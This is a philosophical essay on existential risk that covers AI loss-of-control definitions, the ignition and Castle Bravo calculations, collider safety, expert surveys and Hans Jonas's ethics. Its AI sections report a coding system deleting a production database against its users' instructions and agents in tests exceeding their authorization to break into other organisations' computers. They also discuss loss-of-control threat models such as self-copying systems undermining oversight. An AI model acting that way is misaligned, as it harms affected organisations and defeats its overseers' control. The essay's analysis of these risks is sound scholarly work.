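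The usual objection to calling a technology uncontrollable is that people and institutions still choose whether to develop and use it. In 1971 the United States Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner that many had thought inevitable. Governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons against the wishes of an established industry. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point to the treaties against chemical weapons and the taboo on human cloning as models for a possible ban on advanced AI.

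These examples show that technologies can be stopped, but not that restraint is equally feasible everywhere, because in most of them a country that held back gave up rather little. A country without a supersonic airliner could still fly its citizens across the Atlantic. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think restraint is harder with AI, because developers are in a race and each has strong reasons to continue whatever the others do. This momentum comes from incentives, which governments can sometimes change.

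### What "loss of control" means for AI

Lawmakers and companies began to use the phrase "loss of control" for AI before anyone had agreed on its meaning. The "Loss of Control Playbook" (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, compares the existing definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities is enough. Stix and colleagues point out that on this definition control has arguably been lost already, for instance when a coding system wiped a company's production database after its users had told it to change nothing.

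The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, under which AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". This covers stopping and only one part of reversal, because regaining control does not necessarily undo the damage. Engineers might regain control of a system that had wrecked a power grid and still have to repair the grid. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency plans on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", because a costly recovery is still worth attempting. Where recovery is impossible, the outcome is permanent, though it need not be extinction.

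Definitions also differ over whether the AI has to do anything to escape human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on systems that undermine human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes people who give up control passively, and adds that humans might deliberately release a highly independent system. A country could give up control passively by letting AI systems run its hospitals, banks and courts until nobody remembers how to do the work. It could still switch the systems off, but doing so would be ruinous. Chin and colleagues go further and argue that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if AI disrupts the food supply. By their definition, people have been losing control of things for a very long time. The definition is useful for tracing causes, but it is too broad to pick out an existential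 risk.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use "loss of control" for another situation, in which AI systems hold political power over humanity but leave people much freedom in their own lives. They don't count this as an existential catastrophe, though it might be one under Bostrom's definition if the arrangement were permanent.

None of these definitions covers the spread of a technology to other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses the public release of model weights in a separate section, and the only kind of spread in its section on loss of control is by systems that copy themselves. But any spread makes a technology harder to stop, because a government that wants to shut down a dangerous model has to find every copy.

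Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage that they can contain at great cost, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. They reviewed 130 works by other writers and found 40 relevant scenarios, 12 of which were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. Four of those 12 ended in extinction. The scheme sorts scenarios by severity and by how hard they are to interrupt, but the chart that illustrates it uses the same estimate of economic cost for both. The chart therefore ranks scenarios only by cost and can't show a disaster that is mild but unstoppable, or severe but brief.

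#### Why control might fail

Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, set out the reasoning behind the fear of uncontrollable AI in numbered premises. The first premise is that it is possible to build an AI system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence. The second is that humans may not be able to control a system with such an advantage. The conclusion is that it is possible to build an AI system that humans cannot control. Strictly, the premises support only the weaker conclusion that nobody can assume humans would be able to control such a system, because "may not be able" leaves open the possibility that they always could.

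Vold and Harris support the second premise by citing the opacity and unpredictability of AI. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go with some moves that its engineers had not foreseen and struggled to interpret. But a system can be unpredictable and still be controllable. AlphaGo's engineers had steered it towards winning at Go, and they could have switched it off mid-game. Unpredictability becomes dangerous when a system acts in the world faster than people can notice and respond, as in Perrow's tightly coupled systems.

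The argument also doesn't require a machine that outthinks humans at everything. Vold and Harris note that a narrow system might be enough if it ran something critical, such as military decisions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) likewise holds that AI could threaten humanity's existence without reaching human level.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control would require an AI system that can undermine control, tends to use that ability, and operates in a setting that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree about all three conditions, and some find the scenario implausible. The report, published in February 2026, concluded that systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant abilities but fell well short of what loss of control would require.

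Later that year OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had acted outside their authorization during tests and broken into the computers of other organisations. These cases show that developers can fail to steer their systems and be slow to notice. But the companies could still halt the work once they knew, so the cases do not show that anyone has built a system nobody can stop.

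### Can partial safety make things worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, argue that some AI safety may not be better than none. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks a friend for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so if the friend hands it over, she will die instead of breaking an ankle.

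The argument about AI has four premises. First, a safety failure will certainly happen, where "failure" means something like an event that kills at least 10,000 people. Second, the more powerful AI is at its first failure, the worse the expected outcome. Third, safety measures postpone that failure, which raises the expected power of AI when it happens. Fourth, people should not do what they expect to make things worse. The argument concludes that people should not provide safety measures. For example, suppose the death toll of a first failure doubles with every year of progress. A safeguard that delays the failure by five years would then raise the toll from 10,000 to 320,000.

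The premise that failure is certain depends on whether safety can keep improving. If the chance of failure never drops below 0.1% a year, failure will eventually come, with at least even odds that it comes within about 700 years. But if the chance is 10% in the first decade and halves in every decade after that, the probability that failure never comes is about 81%. Cappelen and colleagues think safety can't improve enough, because every safeguard relies on fallible people and devices. They add that causing harm is easy while safety takes precision, just as any wild throw will break a window but hitting the centre of a dartboard gets harder as the centre shrinks. These are good reasons to expect a lower limit on the risk, but they don't establish how low it is. A limit of 0.1% a year would leave a good deal of time to change course.

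The premise that later failures are worse is plausible up to a point. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that a climber who is already high enough for a fall to kill them loses nothing by going higher. If AI could already cause human extinction, delaying a failure would only give people more years of life, unless some fates are worse than extinction, which they consider possible. They also concede that some measures reduce the harm of a fall as well as its chance, like handles fixed to the rock that a falling climber can grab.

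A deeper problem is that the argument looks mainly at the first failure. The climber's broken ankle ends her climb, but AI developers might carry on after an early failure. If they do, the larger failure still follows, and withholding the safeguard has only added 10,000 deaths to the 320,000. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, a town and a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack bigger, but one should still save it. They reply that the case of AI is less clear, since an early disaster might make later ones less likely. *AI Survival Stories* suggests this could happen if, for example, people used accidents to win support for a ban. The argument against safety measures therefore depends on how likely such a political response is.

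The claim that safety measures make an eventual failure worse holds for measures that help development continue, as chalk helps a climber go higher, but not for measures that stop it. In an online discussion of the paper by Cappelen and colleagues, one reader objected that some safety advocates mainly want a pause or halt to development. Cappelen and colleagues could accept this, since they list a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies their argument might support. On this reading, the argument is against safeguards that mainly make people confident enough to continue, as radar did for captains in fog.

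Even so, anyone who acted on the argument would have to withhold a safeguard that could prevent thousands of deaths, based on a forecast of a larger disaster years later. Cappelen and colleagues don't rule out the reply that nobody can assign probabilities to such events. If that reply is right, nobody can compare the expected harms, so the argument gives no reason to withhold the safeguard.

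## Judging a danger that has no track record

No technology has ever ended humanity, so nobody can estimate the odds from past cases. But a good theory can supply odds without past cases, as it does for Knight's perfect die. Astronomers can use an asteroid's orbit to calculate the chance that it will hit the Earth, even if no asteroid like it has struck in recorded history. Whether the gamble is blind therefore depends on how far one can trust the calculation.

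### The wartime calculation

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, Edward Teller and a few other physicists met in Berkeley to discuss a hydrogen bomb. Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would create unprecedented heat on Earth. At high enough temperatures the nitrogen nuclei in air can fuse, and fusion releases energy, which heats the air nearby. If the air gained energy this way faster than it lost it, the fire would spread around the world. The physicists had the same fear about the hydrogen in the oceans.

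Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the danger of a runaway fire. Compton later recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". In an interview for Web of Stories, Teller remembered that Compton made the danger one of his main arguments for setting up a separate laboratory. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that further calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that such a fire was impossible. It had seemed possible only because Teller had started from very cautious assumptions.

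In a 1946 report, three Manhattan Project scientists, including Teller, set out the reasoning on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Where they lacked measurements, they assumed the worst, for instance that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided. The air still lost more energy than it gained at every temperature, though only about 1.6 times as much at the worst point, around a hundred billion degrees. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their finding that only bombs far larger than any then planned could heat the air that much. They still asked for more work, because their argument was complex and had little experimental support, and they could not rule out the air burning in some more complicated way.

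Accounts differ on how much doubt remained when the first bomb exploded in July 1945. Wiescher and Langanke write in *Manhattan Project Astrophysics* (2024) that ignition "could not be deemed impossible" before the test. According to a 2026 forum post, *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, calculations at Los Alamos had already ruled out Teller's idea. Teller's own view that October was somewhere in between. He told the physicist Enrico Fermi that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air, but thought the risk had been greater at the first test, when the conclusions relied on longer extrapolations from known facts.

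The figure of three in a million that Joy repeats seems to come from an interview Compton gave the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. In Buck's account, it was the chance of ignition above which Compton would have stopped the project. According to Discover, Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, said ignition was simply impossible.

Ord is less troubled by the scientists' answer than by how they reached it. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and people who want a bomb for their country have a motive to find it safe. He would have liked a second team to study the problem independently, and a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead. He also doubts that a handful of scientists in one country had the right to decide for everyone that the checking was thorough enough.

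The answer was correct. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory showed that no nuclear explosion could ignite the air or the sea. The oceans would burn only if they held twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb of 20 million megatons ignited it. But one correct answer is little evidence of how often such calculations go wrong.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online history of weapons and tests, the bomb's designers at Los Alamos expected 6 megatons and thought anything from 4 to 8 possible. (Other accounts put the best guess at 5 or 7.) The bomb yielded 15 megatons, about a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb.

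The error came from the designers' assumption that lithium-7, which made up about 60% of the lithium in the fuel, would be practically inert. They knew that neutrons would turn the rest, lithium-6, into tritium, an excellent fusion fuel. But the fast neutrons from fusion split lithium-7 as well, producing more tritium and so more fusion. Neutrons also split the uranium casing around the fuel, and this fission supplied 10 of the 15 megatons.

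Fallout drifted over inhabited islands. The National Security Archive's *It's the 70th anniversary of the Castle Bravo nuclear test* (2024) describes children on Rongelap, about 110 miles away, playing in flakes that looked like snow. Evacuation began two days after the explosion. Radiation also sickened the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died. The unexpected yield was only part of the cause. The organisers had also misjudged the weather and had not moved the islanders out beforehand.

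Bravo was also not the only bad forecast that spring. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the predictions made before Bravo for five devices that the Americans went on to explode:

| Test | Best guess (megatons) | Range thought possible | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 6 | 4 to 8 | 15 |
| Romeo | 4 | 1.5 to 7 | 11 |
| Koon | 1 | 0.33 to 2.5 | 0.11 |
| Union | 3 to 4 | 1 to 6 | 6.9 |
| Nectar | 1.8 | 1 to 2.5 | 1.69 |

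Four of the five results fell outside the range. Lithium-7 also explains Romeo's result, but it hardly explains Union's, because Union's lithium was 95% lithium-6. Koon was a dud with a design flaw. After Bravo the designers widened their ranges, and the results of four of the five remaining tests fell inside the new ones. The designers got better at estimating their uncertainty because they had survived a large mistake and could learn from it.

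Ord argues that before scientists risk igniting the atmosphere, they should want the chance of a major calculation error to be below 1%. Twelve years after the wartime calculations, American weapons scientists made such an error, even though they had worked on the problem for much longer and understood fusion better. He is therefore unsure that the wartime scientists managed the risk successfully.

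The comparison is limited because Bravo's designers were making a best guess, whereas the ignition calculation was a worst case that deliberately exaggerated the danger. An error as large as Bravo's, a factor of 2.5, would exceed a safety margin of 1.6, but it would have to come on top of those exaggerations and at a temperature the bombs of the day could not produce. The kind of mistake is more worrying than its size, because Bravo's designers left an important reaction out of their model, and adding a margin to the reactions a model includes can't protect against an omission like that.

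### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. Scientists who calculate that a disaster has a one in a billion chance of happening have found its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. Anyone deciding whether to accept the risk also has to allow for the possibility that it isn't:

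P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and the risk of disaster if it does is also 1 in 1,000. Then

P(disaster) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The total risk is one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the total would barely change if the scientists had declared the disaster impossible.

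A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract one to ten of every thousand papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong.

"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because his theory left out heating from radioactivity, which nobody in his day knew about. At the Castle Bravo nuclear test, the physicists understood the theory but built too narrow a model. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. An argument is sound only if its theory, model and calculation are all right,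 and if each has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance of a flaw somewhere is about 0.3%.

If a calculated risk of one in a billion is wrong, the true risk can be much higher but only slightly lower. When the calculated risk is moderate, an error could just as well mean that the danger is smaller. Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't rule out every action, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. With no plausible mechanism either way, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and the calculated one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

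The formula's weak point is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. An experiment can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong. Someone who sets this probability at one in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000 gets a total of one in a billion, exactly what the scientists calculated. The formula is a good reason to distrust very small numbers, but it replaces them with the product of two guesses, and for an unprecedented danger there may be little evidence for the second. More arguments can help, because two independent arguments that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed have only a one in a million chance of both being flawed.

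### The dispute over colliders

Particle physicists had to defend such numbers in public when the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) was about to start at Brookhaven, near New York, in 2000. The main fear was of strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. A strangelet of the wrong kind might absorb the nuclei around it until it had converted the whole Earth. For that to happen, strangelets would have to exist, last long enough and carry a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make them. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes the physicists Glashow and Wilson, who thought most of these conditions unlikely and the last exceedingly unlikely.

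The best evidence for safety came from cosmic rays, which have bombarded the Moon for billions of years, often at higher energies than any collider reaches, without destroying it. This argument has a gap, because debris from a cosmic ray flies off at great speed, while debris from a head-on collision in a machine may move slowly enough to be dangerous. Dar and colleagues, physicists at the European laboratory CERN, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any strangelets made this way would slow down, end up in stars and blow them up, so the number of exploding stars astronomers see sets a limit on the danger. Dar and colleagues put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

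Ord and colleagues count about thirty steps in that argument. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be 0.3%, far more than 2 in a billion. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw that the experts had missed. The safety case had not accounted for the fact that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw and arrived at a lower estimate of the risk, below one in a trillion per year.

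With CERN's Large Hadron Collider, the worry became that it might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek had given theoretical reasons why accelerators could not make them, but according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave a series of arguments that the collider was safe. Theory predicts that small black holes evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have left charged black holes trapped in the Earth long ago. If they neither evaporated nor kept a charge, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each argument matters only if the one before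 it fails.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk and published no probability. But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave a probability of less than 10<sup>−40</sup> in a talk at Oxford, and objects that the chance of such a figure being wrong is far greater than the figure itself. This objection also follows from the formula, and it is hard to answer because no chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to justify a probability that small.

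### How much risk is acceptable?

The physicist Adrian Kent was the most persistent critic of the early assessments. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he wrote that even a one in a million chance of error is "alarmingly high" when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe. He wanted one group of experts to make the case for safety and another to play devil's advocate. He said the published arguments were less robust than the public had been led to think, but he did not claim that the collider was too dangerous.

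According to *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (Kent, 2026), the CERN scientists considered a risk safe enough if it was proven small, or at worst comparable to the natural risks of extinction. This reasoning has some appeal, since people already live with those natural risks. Kent objected that one must multiply the probability by the loss. A limit of 2 in 100,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth allows for about 100,000 expected deaths among people now alive, and no laboratory would get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill that many people. If one also counts future lives, the expected loss is very roughly 10<sup>13</sup>.

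Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, based his own standard on the rules for radiation. He calculated that treating a collider as strictly as other radiation hazards would mean keeping the risk of catastrophe below about 10<sup>−15</sup> a year, even giving no weight to future generations. With the population of the time, that is about one expected death every 160,000 years. Compton's limit of three in a million for a single test was three billion times as high. Kent also proposed that governments agree on a limit before anyone plans a particular experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment join the debate.

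Ord and colleagues showed what a limit on acceptable risk would require, without endorsing a particular limit. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, with 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of disaster must stay below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, which is a generous assumption, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be under 0.15%. They thought that nobody had good grounds for so low a figure and asked for further study before the machine started. Kent's standard is even harder, perhaps impossible, to meet, because no one can show that an argument is reliable to one part in 10<sup>15</sup>. Taken literally, it would rule out any experiment for which somebody can describe a way to cause disaster, however far-fetched. Kent now adds that one should also compare a feared disaster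 with rival hypotheses, so that the many tiny probabilities of vast losses do not paralyse every decision.

### Do expert estimates make the odds known?

For many technologies there is no calculation to check, and the only available numbers are experts' estimates. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the mean was about 16%. Other respondents, asked only about such an outcome resulting from a failure to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one, so these figures depend partly on how the questions were worded.

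In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them specialists and the others "superforecasters", who had done unusually well at predicting world events. They debated for months, with prizes for accuracy and persuasive arguments. These were their median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100:

| Cause | Superforecasters | Specialists in the field |
|---|---|---|
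| Artificial intelligence | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

The debate did little to bring the groups together. In 2025 the Institute checked the predictions that had come due, and overall neither group had done clearly better. Both had badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance and the specialists an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. This suggests caution about both groups' views on AI, but it can't show which group is right about extinction.

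Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts suggests one reason discussion did not help. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, the experts fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a tool people can control and the other as an agent they can't. The camps disagree about which model applies, and more careful arithmetic won't resolve that, just as it wouldn't have helped Bravo's designers, who had the wrong model.

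The case for using such estimates anyway starts from the fact that people have to choose. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against its last launch in 1986 without large statistical trials to draw on. It argues that in most decisions about risk, the probabilities are imprecise, contested and based on experts' qualitative judgements, and that doing nothing is also a choice. Kent's 2026 paper is unusually frank about its estimate. He argues that physics beyond quantum theory might transform computing and AI, puts the chance of one such route in the medium term at 1%, and admits that others may reasonably differ. He has also bet a colleague that a related discovery will come by 2040, staking one case of wine to win a hundred, which is a good bet for him if he puts the chance above about 1%.

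But someone's willingness to bet on a number doesn't by itself give others good reason to trust it. If half the experts say 0.1% and half say 30%, the average is about 15%, which none of them believes. That average is only a fair summary of ignorance, like the 50% chance that Knight's first man gives to drawing a red ball.

The disagreement between the two groups matters only if their estimates lead to different decisions. If the catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as the benefit is good, the bet has a negative expected value when the probability of catastrophe exceeds about 0.1%. The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI and the specialists' 3% are both above that, so someone who trusts either group should refuse. If the catastrophe would be only a hundred times as bad, the limit is about 1%, so the superforecasters' estimate favors taking the bet and the specialists' favors refusing it.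 The better choice is then unclear unless there is a good reason to trust one group over the other.

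## The moral argument against staking humanity

Expert estimates for AI differ so widely that expected value may not settle whether to take the bet. Hans Jonas thought one could reject such a bet without knowing its odds, because the stake does not belong to the person betting. He argued this in "The Element of Wager in Human Action", a short section in the second chapter of *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979 in German, 1984 in English), the book that grew out of his 1972 lecture.

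### Jonas's argument

Jonas did not number his premises. Put in order, they run roughly as follows.

1. All action involves a wager. Nobody fully knows what an act will lead to, and because people's lives are entangled, the stake always includes something that belongs to others.
2. People may risk their own interests and, within limits, those of others. A ban on risking anything of anyone else's would forbid all action, so the limit excludes only reckless or frivolous risks.
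3. Nobody may stake the whole of what others have in order to improve their lot.
4. Modern technology can stake the whole, because its effects can reach the existence of humanity.
5. Foresight lags behind power, so people who deploy a powerful new technology cannot know that they are not staking the whole.

Therefore nobody may deploy, for the sake of improvement, a technology that might destroy humanity.

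The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Most people would allow a woman to open a restaurant with her savings, even though she also risks some of her family's comfort. But she may not stake her neighbours' houses, savings and future wages for a chance to make the whole street rich, even if the odds are good.

Jonas allowed one exception, that total stakes may be justified to avert a supreme evil, though never to obtain a supreme good, since people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. A statesman may risk everything a nation has in a war if the alternative is the nation's destruction. *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1* (Gabriel, 2018) reprints the passage in which Jonas denied this excuse to the great ventures of technology. He wrote that people undertake these ventures to keep improving on what they have achieved, with an earthly paradise as the most ambitious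 goal, and not to save what exists or to end something intolerable.

Jonas's claim is too sweeping as a description of technology. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them small children, and a gene drive against mosquitoes would rescue people who would otherwise die. The claim is more plausible when the stake is humanity as a whole. Malaria does not threaten humanity's existence, so ending it would be an improvement for humanity, however large, rather than a rescue.

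The argument also has a gap between its last premise and its conclusion. Being unsure that a technology is safe doesn't show that it is dangerous, so Jonas needed a further rule for how to act when neither safety nor danger has been shown.

### The rule of fear

Jonas's rule was to give the bad forecast more weight than the good one. He based the rule on our uncertainty about the distant future, even though that uncertainty might seem to make ethics useless for such questions, because anyone can answer a gloomy forecast with a cheerful one.

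He gave three reasons for it. First, a large venture has many more ways to miss its target than to hit it. Evolution proceeds by small steps, so its countless failures never endanger everything at once, whereas modern technology takes big steps. Second, technical developments gather momentum, so people who are free to take the first step may not be free to refuse the next. Third, what evolution has produced, including beings capable of telling good from bad, is an inheritance that people could lose and not be able to replace.

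Jonas also recommended fear as a way of finding out what matters, which he called the "heuristics of fear". According to the Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility*, he thought people are better at recognising an evil than at identifying the highest good. Citizens who could never agree on the ideal city, for example, will readily agree that they don't want theirs to flood. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, explains that this fear differs from the fear of someone facing a violent death. People don't naturally dread what may happen to strangers centuries from now, so they have a duty to imagine it, and then a second duty to let the thought affect them.

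Jonas said that imagined disasters were illustrations, not proofs, since they can show what people value without showing how likely the disaster is. But the rule about forecasts is meant to guide decisions, where likelihood usually counts. *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Bertrand, 2019) confirms that probability was not decisive for Jonas and that the mere possibility of the worst was enough. Jonas, who did not expect the uncertainty ever to clear, was stricter on this point than the precautionary principle that governments later adopted, which lets them adjust their measures as scientists learn more.

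The rule is also hard to test against experience. The Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes Jonas's remark that a prophecy of doom "is made to avert its coming", so it would be unjust to mock the alarmists because things turned out well. That is fair to the people who warned about the ozone layer, but disaster also fails to occur when people heed a false alarm. Sometimes one can tell an averted danger from a false alarm, as chemists could by measuring chlorine and ozone in the stratosphere, but nobody can do this for a danger that exists only in forecasts. The rule also gives no guidance for cases where refusing a technology is itself forecast to have bad results.

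### Does the ban forbid everything?

Almost any act has some remote chance of contributing to the end of humanity. A traveller who boards a plane with a cough might be carrying the first case of a plague that kills everyone. If any possibility of ending humanity counts as staking it, then the traveller is staking humanity, and so is the government that opened the airport.

Jonas addressed his imperative to public policy, not private conduct, so it applies to the government but not to the traveller. Ord and colleagues' answer about the dropped pencil is a better solution because it limits the ban to dangers for which someone has a credible account of how the catastrophe would happen, such as a runaway fire in the atmosphere.

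A ban on every risk to humanity would rule out air travel, which is known to spread plagues. To permit flying, the ban must allow risks below some threshold. Suppose the limit is one in a million for each project. If a thousand projects a year each run that risk, the chance that one of them ends humanity within a thousand years is about 63%. The limit must therefore apply to the combined risk from all projects, and somebody has to decide how much of it each project may take.

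A threshold makes the ban workable, but applying it requires at least a rough estimate of the odds. Jonas's argument was attractive because it seemed to avoid such estimates. With a threshold, the ban is easiest to apply to technologies whose risk is clearly large and hardest to apply to those whose risk might be one in a hundred or one in a billion.

### The exception for averting a supreme evil

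The permission to risk everything to avert a supreme evil could justify the gamble after all. It is hard to think of a better candidate for such an evil than a Nazi atomic bomb, the fear behind the Manhattan Project. Yet Compton did not think even this justified staking humanity.

Jonas seems to have agreed with Compton. His example of a justified total stake was a nation at war. But he wrote, in a sentence Dinneen quotes, that nobody must ever stake "the existence or the essence of man as a whole". On this reading, it can be justified to stake the whole interests of some people, but never those of everyone.

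However, an absolute ban would rule out even gambles that make humanity safer. Suppose an asteroid has a 10% chance of hitting the Earth and destroying humanity. Engineers could try to deflect it, with a 99% chance of success, but a failure would send it straight at us. The attempt stakes humanity's existence, but forbidding it would be perverse because it cuts the danger from 10% to 1%. A more sensible version of Jonas's principle would allow people to risk humanity's future only to reduce the total risk to it.

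This version of the exception still leaves room for an arms race, because a permanent world tyranny is also an existential catastrophe. Suppose two governments can each develop a dangerous technology, and each believes it must do so first because the other would use it to rule the world forever. If one government working slowly would run a 2% risk of destroying humanity, and two governments in a hurry run a 10% risk, the exception has led both into a danger that neither would have chosen. Anyone who appeals to it should therefore show that the evil is really coming and that an agreement could not prevent it. The Manhattan Project would have done poorly on this test, at least in its later years, since Germany never came close to a bomb.

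### Why must humanity continue?

Jonas based the ban on a duty to ensure that human beings exist in the future. In his lecture he conceded that ordinary moral reasoning does not supply this duty. The philosopher Immanuel Kant told people to act only on principles that they could consistently will everyone to follow. But it is not contradictory to imagine humanity coming to an end, or present generations securing their own happiness in a way that prevents later ones from existing. Jonas concluded that the duty could only be grounded in metaphysics, meaning the basic nature of what exists.

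Jonas's book tried to show that humans ought to exist, and Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, traces the steps of the argument. Jonas began with the observation that every organism works continually to stay alive, by taking in matter and renewing itself. He inferred that its life has value for it, whatever humans think, and that nature contains purposes and values that nobody invented. He also held that a world with purposes is infinitely better than one without, and that what is good in this way ought to exist. Since humans can recognise and protect such value, he concluded that there ought to be humans. His model for this kind of obligation was the newborn baby, whose helplessness is enough to oblige its parents to care for it.

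Even a sympathetic reader may doubt the second step. A tapeworm also works to stay alive, but it does not follow that anyone ought to keep it alive. It is also unclear why the argument favours humans, since a planet without them might hold far more striving organisms. Jonas answered that only humans can take responsibility for other living things, although humans cause much of the harm those things need protection from. Dinneen points to an endnote in which Jonas admitted that his starting point "exploits a spontaneous preference" for one of two logically possible alternatives. Bertrand concludes that Jonas never really established the rational metaphysics his ethics required.

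Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, finds Jonas's derivation of the duty untenable but defends the duty on other grounds. He objects to theories of justice that tell each generation what to leave for the next without requiring that there be a next one. Under such a theory, people who leave a depleted world do wrong, but people who deplete it so thoroughly that nobody can be born escape the obligation. He also rejects the philosopher Jan Narveson's view that humanity's survival is a matter of preference, arguing that if a moral principle is binding, people cannot be neutral about whether anyone will exist to follow it.

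The paradox is a real problem for those theories, but the second argument is weaker. A rule can apply in certain circumstances without requiring people to create them. For example, the rule that hosts ought to feed their guests doesn't require anyone to have guests.

Much of the case against the gamble doesn't depend on this duty, because the risk of killing eight billion people is a serious objection on almost any moral view. The duty matters when the living raise no objection, for example if everyone on Earth agreed to take the bet, or if a painless loss of fertility ended the species without killing anyone. Jonas thought that humanity, unlike an individual, could have no right to suicide. People who agree with him but find his metaphysics unconvincing will need another reason for that conclusion.

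### Imposing risks without consent

Future people cannot accept or refuse a gamble. In politics, Jonas argued, "the non-existent has no lobby". Present voters and interest groups press their claims on governments, but by the time later generations could complain, the people to blame will be dead.

It is harder to say how the gamble wrongs future generations. Tiarsmith quotes the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that future generations have rights only if they come into existence, and have no right to come into existence. On that view, a gamble that ends in a lasting tyranny wrongs billions of unborn people, but extinction wrongs none of them because they never live. Consent therefore cannot explain everything that would be bad about extinction. It applies most directly to people now alive, who could at least give or refuse it.

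But requiring everyone's consent would be as paralysing as banning every risk, because any one person could veto a new road. Philosophers have therefore looked for conditions under which people may impose risks on others without their consent.

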